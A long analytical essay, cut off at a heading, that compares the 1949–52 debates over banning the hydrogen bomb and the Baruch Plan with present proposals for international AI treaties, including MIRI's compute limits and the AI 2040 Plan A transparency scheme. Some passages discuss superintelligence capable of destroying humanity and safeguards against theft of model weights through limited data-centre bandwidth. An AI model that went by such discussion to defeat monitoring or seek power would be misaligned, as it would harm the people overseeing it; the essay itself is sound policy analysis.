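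A gap of five months would have mattered little. It typically took several years to get from a successful test to a large number of usable weapons, and the United States had more factories to make them. Meanwhile it could have relied on its atomic bombs. The physicist Hans Bethe (1950) explained in an April article on the hydrogen bomb that the radius of severe blast damage grows only with the cube root of a bomb's power. York put the first Soviet superbomb at about 3 megatons, six times as powerful as King. By Bethe's rule it would have devastated an area about 3.3 times as large (6 to the power of two-thirds), so the Americans could have matched it with three or four bombs like King. The area of fatal burns grows faster, in proportion to power, so matching that would have taken six.

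York argues fairly convincingly that the United States could safely have waited. His argument is weakest where it relies on the Soviet test of August 1953 as a warning. A Soviet government that had signed a pledge and meant to break it would have had good reason to skip that intermediate test. If the first sign of cheating had been the superbomb of November 1955, an American programme of 33 months would have ended in August 1958, almost three years after the Soviet one. The American atomic stockpile would then have had to deter Soviet leaders for much longer. But skipping the test would also have made the Soviet superbomb harder to develop, so it might not have been ready by 1955.

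Bundy accepts York's technical case but not its political implications. He argues that any president who had unilaterally given up the superbomb would have suffered terrible political damage if the Soviet Union had then produced one. This is a good argument against the majority's unconditional promise but a weaker one against a pledge, because a president who caught the Soviet Union breaking the pledge could have started a programme with public support.

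### Whether the two governments missed an opportunity

Bundy believed that Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given but should have had a third. The United States could have proposed a ban on test explosions involving fusion, which each country could have monitored from outside the other's territory. Bundy suggested that "a great opportunity for workable arms control may have been missed" because neither government asked the other whether there was an alternative to building the weapon.

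Bundy blamed the omission partly on secrecy, which kept the committee's members from lobbying for their own advice, and partly on personal hostility. He suspected that Oppenheimer disliked the superbomb's promoters so much that he preferred opposing them outright to looking for a compromise. Oppenheimer understood the idea of a ban, but he told the diplomat George Kennan that any plan less strict than the failed American proposal of 1946 would cause too much argument to win approval in time.

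Bundy's main complaint was that nobody tried to get a ban. He did not claim that Stalin would have accepted one promptly, or that it would have lasted.

Barton Bernstein included the question "A Missed Opportunity to Stop the H-Bomb?" in the title of a 1989 article, and the history he wrote with Galison gives several reasons to doubt that there was one. The failure of the Baruch Plan and the worsening Cold War had already weakened support for restraint among the scientists themselves. According to Bethe, Oppenheimer had concluded by early 1947 that the Soviet attitude was "absolutely rigid" and made international control impossible. Fermi reluctantly accepted that the United States would have to build the superbomb if the Soviet Union did. The scientists who proposed the pledge were therefore addressing a government with little faith in agreements, at a time when many of their colleagues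 had also lost faith in them.

Soviet work on a hydrogen bomb began before Truman made his decision. Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok, writing in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project, date the start of work on the bomb tested in August 1953 to 1948. That year Igor Kurchatov brought a group of Moscow physicists into the thermonuclear programme, including Andrei Sakharov, who became its most famous designer. American restraint in 1950 could at most have persuaded Soviet leaders to stop a programme already under way before it reached a test.

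Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria already understood what the hydrogen bomb could do and would have gone ahead with it whatever the Americans did. He thought they would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness and tried to exploit it. Sakharov was a young physicist in 1949 and had no part in deciding policy, but he knew the programme from the inside and had no reason to flatter the men who ran it.

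His judgment seriously weakens the majority's hope that the Soviet Union would follow an American example. It is a weaker objection to Fermi and Rabi's position. An American test would have been as visible as a Soviet one, so a trick would have been hard to hide, and American weakness would have been hard to exploit while the United States remained free to resume work. The 1948 start date is also inconclusive, because American physicists had studied the superbomb since 1942, and a pledge that allowed theory to continue would have allowed what both sides were already doing.

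The balance in ordinary atomic bombs is a better reason to expect that Stalin would have refused a ban on superbombs. The United States had 56 atomic bombs in January 1949, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the Soviet Union tested its first only that August. A ban would have left the Soviet Union behind in the weapons that remained legal. Lawrence and Alvarez thought that Stalin had every incentive to concentrate on the superbomb for this reason. But a ban would also have spared him a race against a richer country, which reached the superbomb three years before the Soviet Union did. He might have seen it either way, and no American official tried to find out.

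Offering Stalin talks on the hydrogen bomb in early 1950 would have risked very little. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam came up with the workable design about a year later, while physicists were preparing for the tests of spring 1951. Los Alamos could have continued its calculations during six months of talks and lost almost nothing if the talks failed. The offer would have revealed that American officials thought a superbomb might be possible, but Truman made that public in his announcement of 31 January.

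### The attempt to postpone the first test

By 1952 the Americans knew what to build and had scheduled the Mike test for 1 November, three days before a presidential election. Vannevar Bush feared that the test would end the last chance to keep the weapon from existing. He served on a panel that advised the State Department on disarmament, with Oppenheimer as chairman and Bundy as secretary. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) show that he and Oppenheimer met senior officials on 6 May, so the panel had direct access to the department.

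Bush proposed a ban on superbomb tests much like the one implied by Fermi and Rabi. *An Account of the Report of the State Department's Disarmament Panel*, by johnw, explains that the ban would need no inspections because the explosions would be so large. Bush and Oppenheimer urged Acheson to delay partly because they thought Soviet scientists would learn a great deal from the fallout.

Acheson would not try to stop a programme with so much technical success and political support behind it. The proposal never reached Truman. Someone did suggest, for unrelated reasons, that Truman wait until after the election, but he objected to letting politics affect national security.

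A delay of a few months would not have left the United States exposed. Mike weighed about 80 tons, far too heavy to be a weapon, and American planners expected the first bombs to enter the stockpile at least 18 months after a successful test. The Soviet Union was three years away from a comparable test. Acheson and his colleagues could not know this, but they knew that the Soviets had not yet tested a superbomb.

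The terms had become less equal since 1949, however. A ban in 1952 would have left the United States with a promising design that it could test soon after an agreement collapsed, while the Soviet Union had nothing similar. This made the proposal safer for Washington than the original pledge and less attractive to Moscow. It was also harder to win support for the proposal at home, because American officials would have had to give up a weapon they expected to work, whereas in the autumn of 1949 they had only a theory and were short of tritium.

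### The parallel with superintelligence

Few advocates of an AI treaty treat the hydrogen bomb as a separate precedent. Guerreschi and ControlAI take their precedent from 1946, and the Scientific American essay treats the two episodes as one. But 1949 is in several ways the better comparison for a preventive AI treaty.

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had a hydrogen bomb yet, so an agreement would not have required one country to disarm first and trust the other to comply. This would have removed most of the staging problem that defeated the Baruch Plan. The agreement would have prohibited only the hydrogen bomb, leaving atomic bombs, reactors and theoretical research alone, much as some proposals to ban superintelligence would permit ordinary AI. The bomb's advocates in 1949 relied heavily on the fear that the Soviet Union would build it first, although they knew very little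 about Soviet progress.

Miotti's argument about timing resembles Fermi and Rabi's reasoning. They thought a ban on the superbomb would work because nobody could build one without setting off a huge explosion, and he thinks a ban on advanced AI would work because nobody can yet build it without huge data centres. Both bans depend on a step that a cheat cannot skip or easily hide. It is harder to establish whether training an AI system is such a step.

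Other features of the episode make it a misleadingly easy case. The General Advisory Committee wrote that the superbomb had "no known or foreseen nonmilitary applications", so giving it up would not have deprived anyone of medicines or profits. York's reassurance also depended on the atomic stockpile, which could deter a country that broke the pledge. A government that stopped short of superintelligence would need comparable protection against a rival that did not, and ordinary AI systems might not provide it.

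Teller had raised a broader objection to acting early in a letter to Fermi in October 1945. He argued that international control might be more stable if it rested on "the knowledge of the full extent of the problem", which he saw as a reason to continue the research. Some later history supports his argument, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere only in 1963, when both had hydrogen bombs. But by then it was too late to prevent the weapon, and controlling a technology after it exists is a poor substitute for prevention if the first use or the first accident might be catastrophic.

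### What the episode says about the three claims

The decision to build the hydrogen bomb is the clearest support so far for claim (b), that nobody seriously tested whether a deal was available. The United States made no offer in 1949 or 1950, although two of its most distinguished advisers had suggested one in writing, and the Soviet government did not raise the subject either. In 1946 the United States had at least made an offer and received an answer.

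Claim (c), that avoidable errors made a deal less likely, has moderate support. Truman could have asked for a study of the pledge, and excessive secrecy kept the people who proposed it from arguing for it. Better staff work might well have produced an American offer, but whether that would have made agreement much more likely depends on Stalin.

There is still no direct evidence for claim (a), that a deal was available. The pledge avoided the foreign inspectors whom Soviet diplomats had resisted, which makes it more plausible than anything proposed in 1946. But Sakharov's testimony and the Soviet Union's inferiority in atomic bombs both suggest that Stalin would probably have refused, or signed and continued in secret. York thought there was "much less than an even chance" that restraint would have kept the superbomb from being built. He still thought restraint was worth trying, because he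 calculated that the United States would have lost so little if it had failed.

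## Plans for AI modelled on the Baruch Plan

Two proposals from 2024 apply the 1946 American plans for nuclear control to AI. Rufo Guerreschi's Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI wants a powerful treaty organisation and has focused mostly on how to get states to agree to one. The academics Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager went back to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report and asked what an international body would have to control.

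### The Coalition and the body it wants

Guerreschi first announced the Coalition in July 2024, in *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI*. In *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (2025), he dates its formal launch to 18 December 2024. The Coalition grew out of his Trustless Computing Association, a Geneva group that works on secure digital communications. Its ten member organisations include PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, and a working group of the World Federalist Movement. The Coalition reports that it has one full-time director (Guerreschi), a part-time chief operating officer and no office, and that it spends about $7,500 a month.

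Guerreschi's funding application, *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, describes an organisation with three parts. A safety agency would set and enforce worldwide standards, a public laboratory would develop safe AI, and a security agency would build trustworthy computer systems for governing it all. The application puts the laboratory's funding at several hundred billion dollars. A few months earlier, in *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence*, Guerreschi had expected the laboratory and the treaty organisation together to cost at least $15 billion.

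In that essay he also wanted the laboratory to run a large research programme on safe superintelligence, in case it had to build it before someone else did. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants assigned weapons research to their proposed Authority for a similar reason. But in his later appeal for funds, Guerreschi writes that a treaty would be good only if it reliably prevented superintelligence. An organisation that exists to prevent superintelligence would need very different rules from one preparing to build it.

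### A constituent assembly in place of great-power talks

Guerreschi's main innovation is a procedure in which as few as seven diverse states would first agree on the mandate of an assembly and the rules for electing it. Other states would then join, and the assembly would write a charter. Guerreschi's *Harnessing AI* proposes weighting votes mainly by population and GDP. His *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention lead to the governance we need for AI?* proposes that the charter become binding once 65 per cent of the participating states have ratified it. The United States and China could join only together, so that neither could turn the organisation against the other.

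He takes the model from the American constitution. The thirteen states could amend their first constitution only by unanimous consent, but the convention of 1787 got around this by letting the new one take effect once nine had ratified it. However, the new constitution bound only the states that ratified it. Rhode Island stayed out until May 1790, and gave in after the US Senate voted to cut off its trade. It is hard to imagine seven states, or even seventy, forcing the United States or China to join a treaty that way.

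His other precedent is the International Criminal Court. In *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit* (2024), he notes that a campaign begun by the World Federalist Movement and small states such as Trinidad and Tobago led to a court with 124 member states. This is good evidence that small states can create a serious institution. But the United States, China and Russia have never joined the court. An AI treaty with the same membership would leave out the United States and China, the two countries it most needed to restrain.

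According to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, China and 28 other countries created a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2026. They went ahead with only one of the two superpowers, which Guerreschi's joint-entry rule was meant to avoid.

### The campaign to persuade Trump

In January 2025 Guerreschi wrote that the world could not rely on the United States and China to define the treaty, because other states would refuse to obey strict rules they had not helped to write. By 2026 he had nearly reversed this view, arguing that even a perfect treaty with a hundred signatories would not matter without those two countries, so "it is all in the hands of two men". Guerreschi took Trump to be the obstacle, since Xi Jinping had repeatedly called for global governance of AI.

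The Coalition therefore set out to persuade about a dozen people who might influence Trump, including Vice President JD Vance, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Steve Bannon. It wrote a 356-page memo with a profile of each person's interests and beliefs and a strategy for persuading them. In October 2025 Guerreschi toured the San Francisco Bay Area and Washington, and the Coalition says the trip produced more than 85 contacts, 23 of them officials at AI companies.

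On the forum LessWrong, one reader of Guerreschi's *Persuading Trump of a proper US China led AI treaty* argued that Trump's record of rejecting treaties predicts that he will reject more, however badly he needs a success. Guerreschi replied that low approval ratings make Trump easier for trusted advisers to persuade, even if vanity motivates him. Another reader liked the idea and planned to donate, but wondered whether people from the intellectual fringe were suited to lobbying powerful people.

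The campaign aimed at a meeting between Trump and Xi that it expected in April 2026, but they met in Beijing in May. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that the two delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the strongest models. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it was "of utmost importance" that America keep its lead. The talks fell far short of a binding treaty. The Coalition held a roundtable in Washington in September and then switched to private consultations. It says it has working channels to four of its twelve targets, though being in contact with them is far from having their support.

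### The Coalition's account of 1946

Guerreschi's essays and speeches include a good deal of history, and some of it is wrong.

| Claim | Record |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union answered the Baruch Plan with "a similar proposal" | The Gromyko Plan rejected international ownership and put the ban on weapons before the controls |
| The plan could not get past the vetoes of the five permanent members | Only the Soviet Union among the five opposed it. Its veto came in June 1948, long after the talks had stalled |
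| The plan amounted to "a federal and democratic world government" | The Authority would have governed atomic energy. States would have kept their armies, and the veto on everything except atomic offences |
| Oppenheimer largely wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, with the secretary of state and the head of the atomic commission | Oppenheimer was the leading scientist among five consultants. Acheson was under secretary, and the commission did not yet exist |
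| Negotiations lasted one or two years | They lasted from June 1946 to November 1949 |
| By 1951 both countries were making bombs 3,000 times as destructive as Hiroshima's | The first superbomb, in November 1952, was about 1,000 times as powerful as the first atomic bombs. The Soviet Union had nothing comparable until 1955 |
| The United States made a radical plan official policy within a year of Hiroshima | Correct: it took ten months |
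| The United States proposed the plan on the day Trump was born | Correct: 14 June 1946 |

Most of these mistakes do little to weaken the proposal, but the first two matter because Guerreschi's remedy depends on them. The two governments disagreed over ownership and over who should take the first risk. A better voting rule might have produced an agreement if their plans had been similar and the voting rule had kept them apart. Elsewhere, Guerreschi himself describes the Gromyko Plan as a call to destroy all nuclear weapons, which conflicts with the claim that the two plans were similar.

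### The international monopoly of Emery-Xu and colleagues

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares ways to govern "transformative AI", meaning AI that rapidly and irreversibly changes some area of economic or social life. One option is an International Monopoly, in which nobody could build such a system without a single international body.

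These plans revive the Acheson–Lilienthal idea for much the same reason the consultants had in 1946, which is that permitted work is hard to tell from forbidden work. The same chips can train a harmless AI system or a dangerous one. A body that controlled the chips would not have to supervise each country's training runs.

Chips would take the place of uranium. The body might control the supply chains for advanced chips, monitor where the chips go, and keep training techniques secret. States and companies could still write code and analyse data themselves. The paper acknowledges that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to train a given system, so the body's control over the technology could weaken even if it never lost a chip.

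The paper also considers a monopoly that needs less policing. If large AI projects have a big enough advantage over small ones, the United States and the European Union could pool their resources and get so far ahead that even other great powers would stop trying to catch them. But China would see such a monopoly much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that the great powers might not accept it.

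They name the erosion of national sovereignty as the likely price of any monopoly, and examine it mostly as a question of security. The body might seize power for itself, or a group of states might capture it and shut the others out. Poorer countries in particular would hesitate to trust rich ones with it. The paper suggests three protections:

- The body would have no armed forces, so it could not easily turn its technology into domination.
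- Large training runs would need cryptographic "keys" from several major powers, so that any of them could stop a run by withholding consent. Researchers have only begun to explore whether this is possible.
- The body would put its data centres somewhere exposed, so that any major power could destroy them with a conventional strike.

The last suggestion reverses an idea from 1946. The consultants' "strategic balance" gave each nation plants to seize if the agreement collapsed, whereas here each major power would have a site to bomb. Both the keys and the exposed site protect strong states much better than weak ones. A small country would have neither a key nor a bomber, and it would lose nearly all its sovereignty.

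Emery-Xu and colleagues do not endorse the monopoly. They think it is too soon to tell which arrangement would work best, but that the most feasible is a club of AI powers that keeps the technology from spreading, agrees on norms for using it and compensates the countries it excludes. They find no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology that had no substitute. When the great powers gave up biological weapons in 1972, for example, they already had nuclear ones.

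### Whether either design removes the causes of failure

The veto was a smaller obstacle to a deal in 1946 than Stalin's determination to have a bomb, the order in which each side would take its risks, the danger of letting in inspectors, and weak support in Washington.

A constituent assembly removes the veto only while states are writing the treaty. The United States and China could still refuse to sign a charter that others had written. The joint-entry rule makes this worse, since either country could keep both out by refusing to join. The weighted votes might not reassure them either. If population and GDP counted equally and every state took part, the two would have about a third of the votes, so the other states could outvote them even when they voted together. Soviet diplomats refused to give up the veto because they feared being outvoted, and the United States and China would have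 the same fear under Guerreschi's rules.

His campaign in Washington makes more sense, because weak American support was one of the causes. But he promises Trump a chance to "secure and future-proof US economic leadership, prevent Chinese dominance". The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI's *The ASI Race*, a draft programme for a symposium in Rome, asks whether a deal could "contain China". Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues' warning that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage, which is how they explain the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan. Persuading the White House on these terms could therefore make China less willing to agree.

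Guerreschi's confidence in Beijing also rests largely on Xi's public statements. Stalin publicly endorsed strict international control in October 1946, but the Americans learned little from this about what he would accept. Guerreschi was more cautious in his 2024 keynote, where he called China's language encouraging but added that each month without action made it more likely that the aim was hegemony.

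The international monopoly addresses more of the real causes of the Baruch Plan's failure. It would need less intrusive inspection, and its keys are a clever answer to the dispute over the veto. Either superpower could stop the dangerous activity itself by withholding its key, even if a Security Council veto shielded the offender from punishment. Neither would have to trust a majority of other states or wait for the Council to act.

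But the keys would work only on chips within the system, and both countries already have large data centres outside it. Someone would have to hand over chips or open facilities first. The United States would worry about giving up its lead, and China about giving up its efforts to make its own advanced chips before it could be sure of getting any from the new body. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that any scheme based on verification must account for how to get there from the present and where each major power would stand if it collapsed, and that a monopoly faces the same security concerns. Neither they nor Guerreschi, in the proposals described here, suggest a sequence of steps, so the staging problem that divided Baruch and Gromyko remains largely unresolved.

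The proponents' best answer is that they are starting from a better position, because one country already had the bomb in 1946, whereas nobody has superintelligence. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that verifiable limits might be easiest to agree on before any country pulls far ahead or has capabilities it wants to hide, which would make the first concessions smaller. Guerreschi adds that the superpowers' approval should be "the end goal and not the starting point". On this view, other states should prepare a treaty now because opinion can change quickly after a shock, as it did in the ten months after Hiroshima.

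This is a good reason to draft treaties early, since drafting takes little effort and there is no time for it in a crisis, but it is a weaker reason to expect the superpowers to sign one. The Americans had a detailed plan by March 1946, and Stalin still did not want it. The advantage of an equal start may also be disappearing, if Bessent's remark about keeping the American lead reflects what the US government wants.

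## Proposals to ban or delay superintelligence

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI wants a world authority for AI. Three other proposals focus more narrowly on superintelligence. ControlAI wants governments to prohibit it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. MIRI has drafted a treaty to halt work on superintelligence, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040 and make nearly all AI research public in the meantime.

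| | ControlAI | MIRI's draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would forbid | Developing superintelligence | Developing superintelligence, training AI above a set scale, and some AI research | Racing to superintelligence; development continues at a limited pace |
| Verification | Tracking chips and watching data centres by satellite | Inspectors in declared data centres and control of chip production | American and Chinese auditors in data centres, and public research records |
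| Who starts | The United States, with a ban at home | The United States and China together | The United States and China together |
| Nuclear models | The Baruch Plan as a lost chance; later arms control | Treaties that states signed and carried out | Mutually assured destruction |

### ControlAI: from the Baruch Plan to SALT

In an August 2024 essay, ControlAI laments the failure of the Baruch Plan but draws most of its practical advice from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1969. Their first agreement, in 1972, froze the number of strategic missile launchers. Each government monitored the other mainly through satellites and other remote sensing, which reduced the need for inspectors. ControlAI believes this built the trust that later made deeper cuts possible. For AI, it suggests starting with shared technical standards, shared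 code repositories or outside audits. An international organisation could then limit dangerous AI and pay for beneficial uses, which would give every member a stake in the agreement.

SALT is a good precedent for verification but an awkward one for acting early. The United States and the Soviet Union reached the first SALT agreement 27 years after Hiroshima, when both had large arsenals, and it limited weapons that already existed. ControlAI also draws a strange lesson from 1946. It blames the failure on states' reluctance to give up sovereignty, then calls giving up such power "largely symbolic". But Stalin would have had to make real concessions, opening his uranium mines and stopping his bomb programme.

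In a June 2026 article in Persuasion, Andrea Miotti argues that the United States should prohibit superintelligence at home and then negotiate an international ban. He does not mention the Baruch Plan. Member countries would stop anyone from building superintelligence on their territory, and could use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence to deter non-members. He thinks they could monitor the ban because so few companies make the necessary hardware. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly to designs by the American company NVIDIA, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that TSMC needs. Satellites can also find the data centres. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

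A satellite image cannot show whether the chips in a building are being used to train a new system or to answer customers' questions, and Miotti does not explain how members would tell the difference. This leaves a larger gap in verification than SALT had, since SALT could be verified mostly by counting launchers from above.

His nuclear precedent is non-proliferation. He writes that people once thought it was politically impossible too, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the countries that refrained from using nuclear weapons had already built them, so their restraint is weak evidence that countries would agree not to build something. Non-proliferation has also failed several times. The commentary to MIRI's draft agreement points out that India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea built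 them after leaving it. The world has survived these failures, but MIRI thinks it might not survive a single superintelligence.

In September, Miotti (2026) also made an argument about timing in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urging governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

### MIRI's limits on training

MIRI would prefer to ban AI systems based on what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training them. Its draft agreement, published in November 2025, therefore limits how much computation developers may use. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

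- Below 10²² FLOP, developers could train systems without asking anyone.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to disclose their code and data, and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, they could not train at all, apart from special exceptions for uses such as medicine.
- They could not give a system that already existed more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.

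Developers have already passed the draft's upper limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by 2025 companies had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵. People could keep using these models, but no company could train a successor on the same scale. MIRI cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for a limit below the current level. The draft therefore demands more than the pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed in 1949, which would have left existing weapons alone.

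To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft gives them 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips into declared facilities open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. An international technical body would monitor chip factories and approve sales, and both governments would also use their own intelligence services to look for hidden data centres.

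The limits on cluster size and training reinforce each other. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone cheating with a cluster just small enough to avoid inspection would therefore make very slow progress on a new model. The limits are much weaker for existing models. The same cluster could reach 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks, and someone who had obtained a powerful model could carry out forbidden further training on it before anyone noticed.

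Better algorithms would also erode the limits. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, in a little over two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a system as capable as one that takes 10²⁵ today. MIRI therefore wants to ban or control research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), one precedent is the "born secret" doctrine of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which certain nuclear information is secret from the moment someone produces it. It is an awkward precedent because the same Act had given Soviet negotiators a reason to doubt the Baruch Plan, but under MIRI's version staff from all member countries would run the restrictions together.

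### The veto and the states that stay out

Baruch wanted to remove the veto over punishments, but MIRI's proposed agreement would give one to each of its founders, the United States and China. The two would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and either could overrule the technical body. This makes the agreement easier for both to join. But the Council presumably could not find either country guilty without that country's consent, so each would have to rely on its own intelligence gathering and power to retaliate. Acheson's advisers accepted much the same arrangement in 1946, when they defended their plan as a warning system.

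Under MIRI's proposal, countries that stayed out of the agreement could not own or run large numbers of AI chips, or the factories that make them. Members could punish an attempt to build superintelligence with trade restrictions, visa bans and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities involved. MIRI argues that an agreement between the United States and China alone would last only until another country caught up, probably in a couple of years. It expects nearly all states to join because of American and Chinese influence, and because members would get security and access to AI for permitted uses. That may be right for small countries, but it is less convincing for Russia and other nuclear-armed states, which the two founders, the United States and China, could not safely bomb.

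MIRI also proposes reaching the full agreement through a sequence of small steps, which neither side offered in 1946. The United States and China would begin by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and by keeping track of their own chips. They would then set up secure channels between officials, tell each other about major training runs in advance and test inspection methods together. They would accept binding limits only after that. The early steps would demand little of either country and would be useful even if the talks later collapsed, so neither would have to take a large risk until the end, when both would have to put their chips under inspection within four months and the United States would give up its lead.

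The precedents in MIRI's draft are mostly agreements that governments carried out, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the START treaties, which cut American and Soviet long-range weapons. The Baruch Plan is not among them. Aaron Scher, who helped write the draft, cautions in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that such precedents show only that states have done similar things before, not that a ban on superintelligence would be normal or easy. MIRI cites the protocol on blinding lasers as an example of banning a weapon before anyone uses it, but concedes that this would not stop anyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident. David Abecassis, who also helped write the draft, prefers to compare the agreement to a military alliance between former enemies who face an urgent common threat. The comparison is apt, and it shows how much depends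 on both governments seeing superintelligence as a threat, which is not how Stalin saw the atomic bomb.

### Plan A: delay and publicity

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, presents its Plan A as a scenario rather than a draft treaty. The United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. Large-scale AI research stops for about six months and then resumes at a pace the two governments control. Dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and their four co-authors recommend the deal to governments but do not predict that they will make it.

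The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* proposes that companies do their research in special data centres with American and Chinese monitoring equipment. Nearly all their code, experiments and algorithms would be available to anyone who asked. The model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, would stay secret so that nobody could copy a finished system. To protect them, each data centre would send out only about one megabyte of information a second and publish a copy of everything it sent. At that speed, sending out a one-terabyte set of weights would take more than eleven days, using the whole connection, and the weights would have to go unnoticed in the published copy.

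Publication would also weaken some of the incentives to race. For example, many researchers value being able to read the reasoning that AI systems write out before answering. A company might still develop systems that reason in a form humans cannot read if it thought a competitor would do so first. But if it had to publish the method immediately, it would lose the safety benefit of readable reasoning without gaining an advantage over its competitors.

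The drawback of full publicity is that secret projects could use the published research too. The AI Futures Project very roughly estimates that about 67 per cent of new algorithmic progress would leak under full publicity, compared with 14 per cent if researchers were sealed inside secure data centres. It accepts this because it worries more about badly designed regulation than about secret projects. But in *Additional Research for Plan A*, a member of the team admits to "substantial uncertainty" about such projects, and the choice of full publicity depends heavily on how large they could become.

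On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *AI 2040* objected to Plan A because researchers might find and publish an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware, which would make monitoring large data centres useless. The reader wanted to restrict publication to slow research down. A member of the *AI 2040* team replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but that a stricter ban on research, which the scenario calls Plan S, "might even be better than Plan A". Plan S is close to what MIRI wants.

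### Plan A and Bohr's openness

Bohr expected the American nuclear lead to run out whatever Washington did. The AI Futures Project similarly doubts that secrecy can last, since it considers algorithms extremely difficult to hide from a determined government. Plan A would combine shared science with control, as Bohr wanted, by publishing algorithms while auditors monitor the chips. Bostrom's warning about open research suggests that such monitoring is necessary.

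The AI Futures Project makes its case for transparency without mentioning Bohr. Other writers draw the comparison, including Jogalekar, who argues in *What Would an AI Treaty Between Countries Look Like?* that secrecy produced distrust and an arms race but did not stop nine countries from getting nuclear weapons. Secrecy did fail to contain the bomb, but that does not show that openness would have done better.

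Bohr and the AI Futures Project also differ in why they want openness. Bohr hoped it would create trust between governments, and wanted it to begin before they had agreed on the details of control. The AI Futures Project wants an arrangement that works without trust. It favors openness mainly so that outside experts can check whether companies and regulators are making good decisions, and secondly because secrecy would make it easier for a company or government to abuse its power. The openness it proposes is also narrower, covering AI research but not the social conditions and military preparations that Bohr wanted every country to reveal.

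If the deal collapsed, dozens of companies would have nearly the best algorithms, and the crowded race that Bostrom feared could begin at once. Plan A addresses this risk with "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's AI chips. The name comes from mutually assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. ControlAI treats that situation as the dangerous result of the Baruch Plan's failure, whereas the AI Futures Project would deliberately create a version of it in which the targets are data centres rather than cities.

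### Which proposals need the missed opportunity

Only ControlAI's 2024 essay depends on the missed-opportunity argument, and only in part. If no deal was possible in 1946, the essay is wrong that there was an alternative to the nuclear near-disasters, but its advice on verification would still hold because that advice comes from SALT.

Miotti's 2026 case for a ban rests on the danger of superintelligence and on the belief that monitoring will get harder. MIRI gives the same reasons and adds that a system capable of catastrophe would need much more intrusive controls once it was trained, because inspectors would then also have to monitor how people used it. Plan A rests on a forecast of what an AI race would do. A reader could accept any of these arguments and still believe that Stalin would have refused every offer.

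That independence makes the proposals more robust, but it also leaves them without the reassurance of a successful precedent. SALT, START and the Non-Proliferation Treaty show that rivals can limit weapons they already understand, but they don't show that rivals will give up a powerful technology before it exists, which is what advocates most need governments to do.

### The reply to Miotti

In a reply to Miotti in Persuasion, a writer with long experience of computing rejects the idea that superintelligence is a danger. The writer argues that intelligence, like beauty, is a judgment, so it makes little sense to talk of machines exceeding human intelligence. The writer adds that programs have helped to write other programs for decades and that self-improvement eventually levels off, and dismisses the idea that AI systems will form their own goals and decide to exterminate people. A ban, in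 the writer's view, could block work on vaccines, including a universal one, and on other defences against disaster. The writer opposes a ban but supports regulation, and wants governments to test and approve the more powerful systems.

Miotti and MIRI had already answered parts of this. Miotti argues that developers do not understand what they are building, and cites an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of what happens inside AI models. MIRI avoids the problem of measuring intelligence by defining superintelligence in terms of abilities, as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. On vaccines, the draft agreement permits specialised medical AI and the continued use of existing models, but this is only a partial answer, since a more capable general system might find treatments that the specialised ones miss.

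The point about levelling off is correct but proves little, because self-improvement could level off far above human ability. The advocates cannot show that it will get that far either. But MIRI argues that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt, so to defeat that argument critics have to show that the chance is much lower.

### Whether a pause would help a rival

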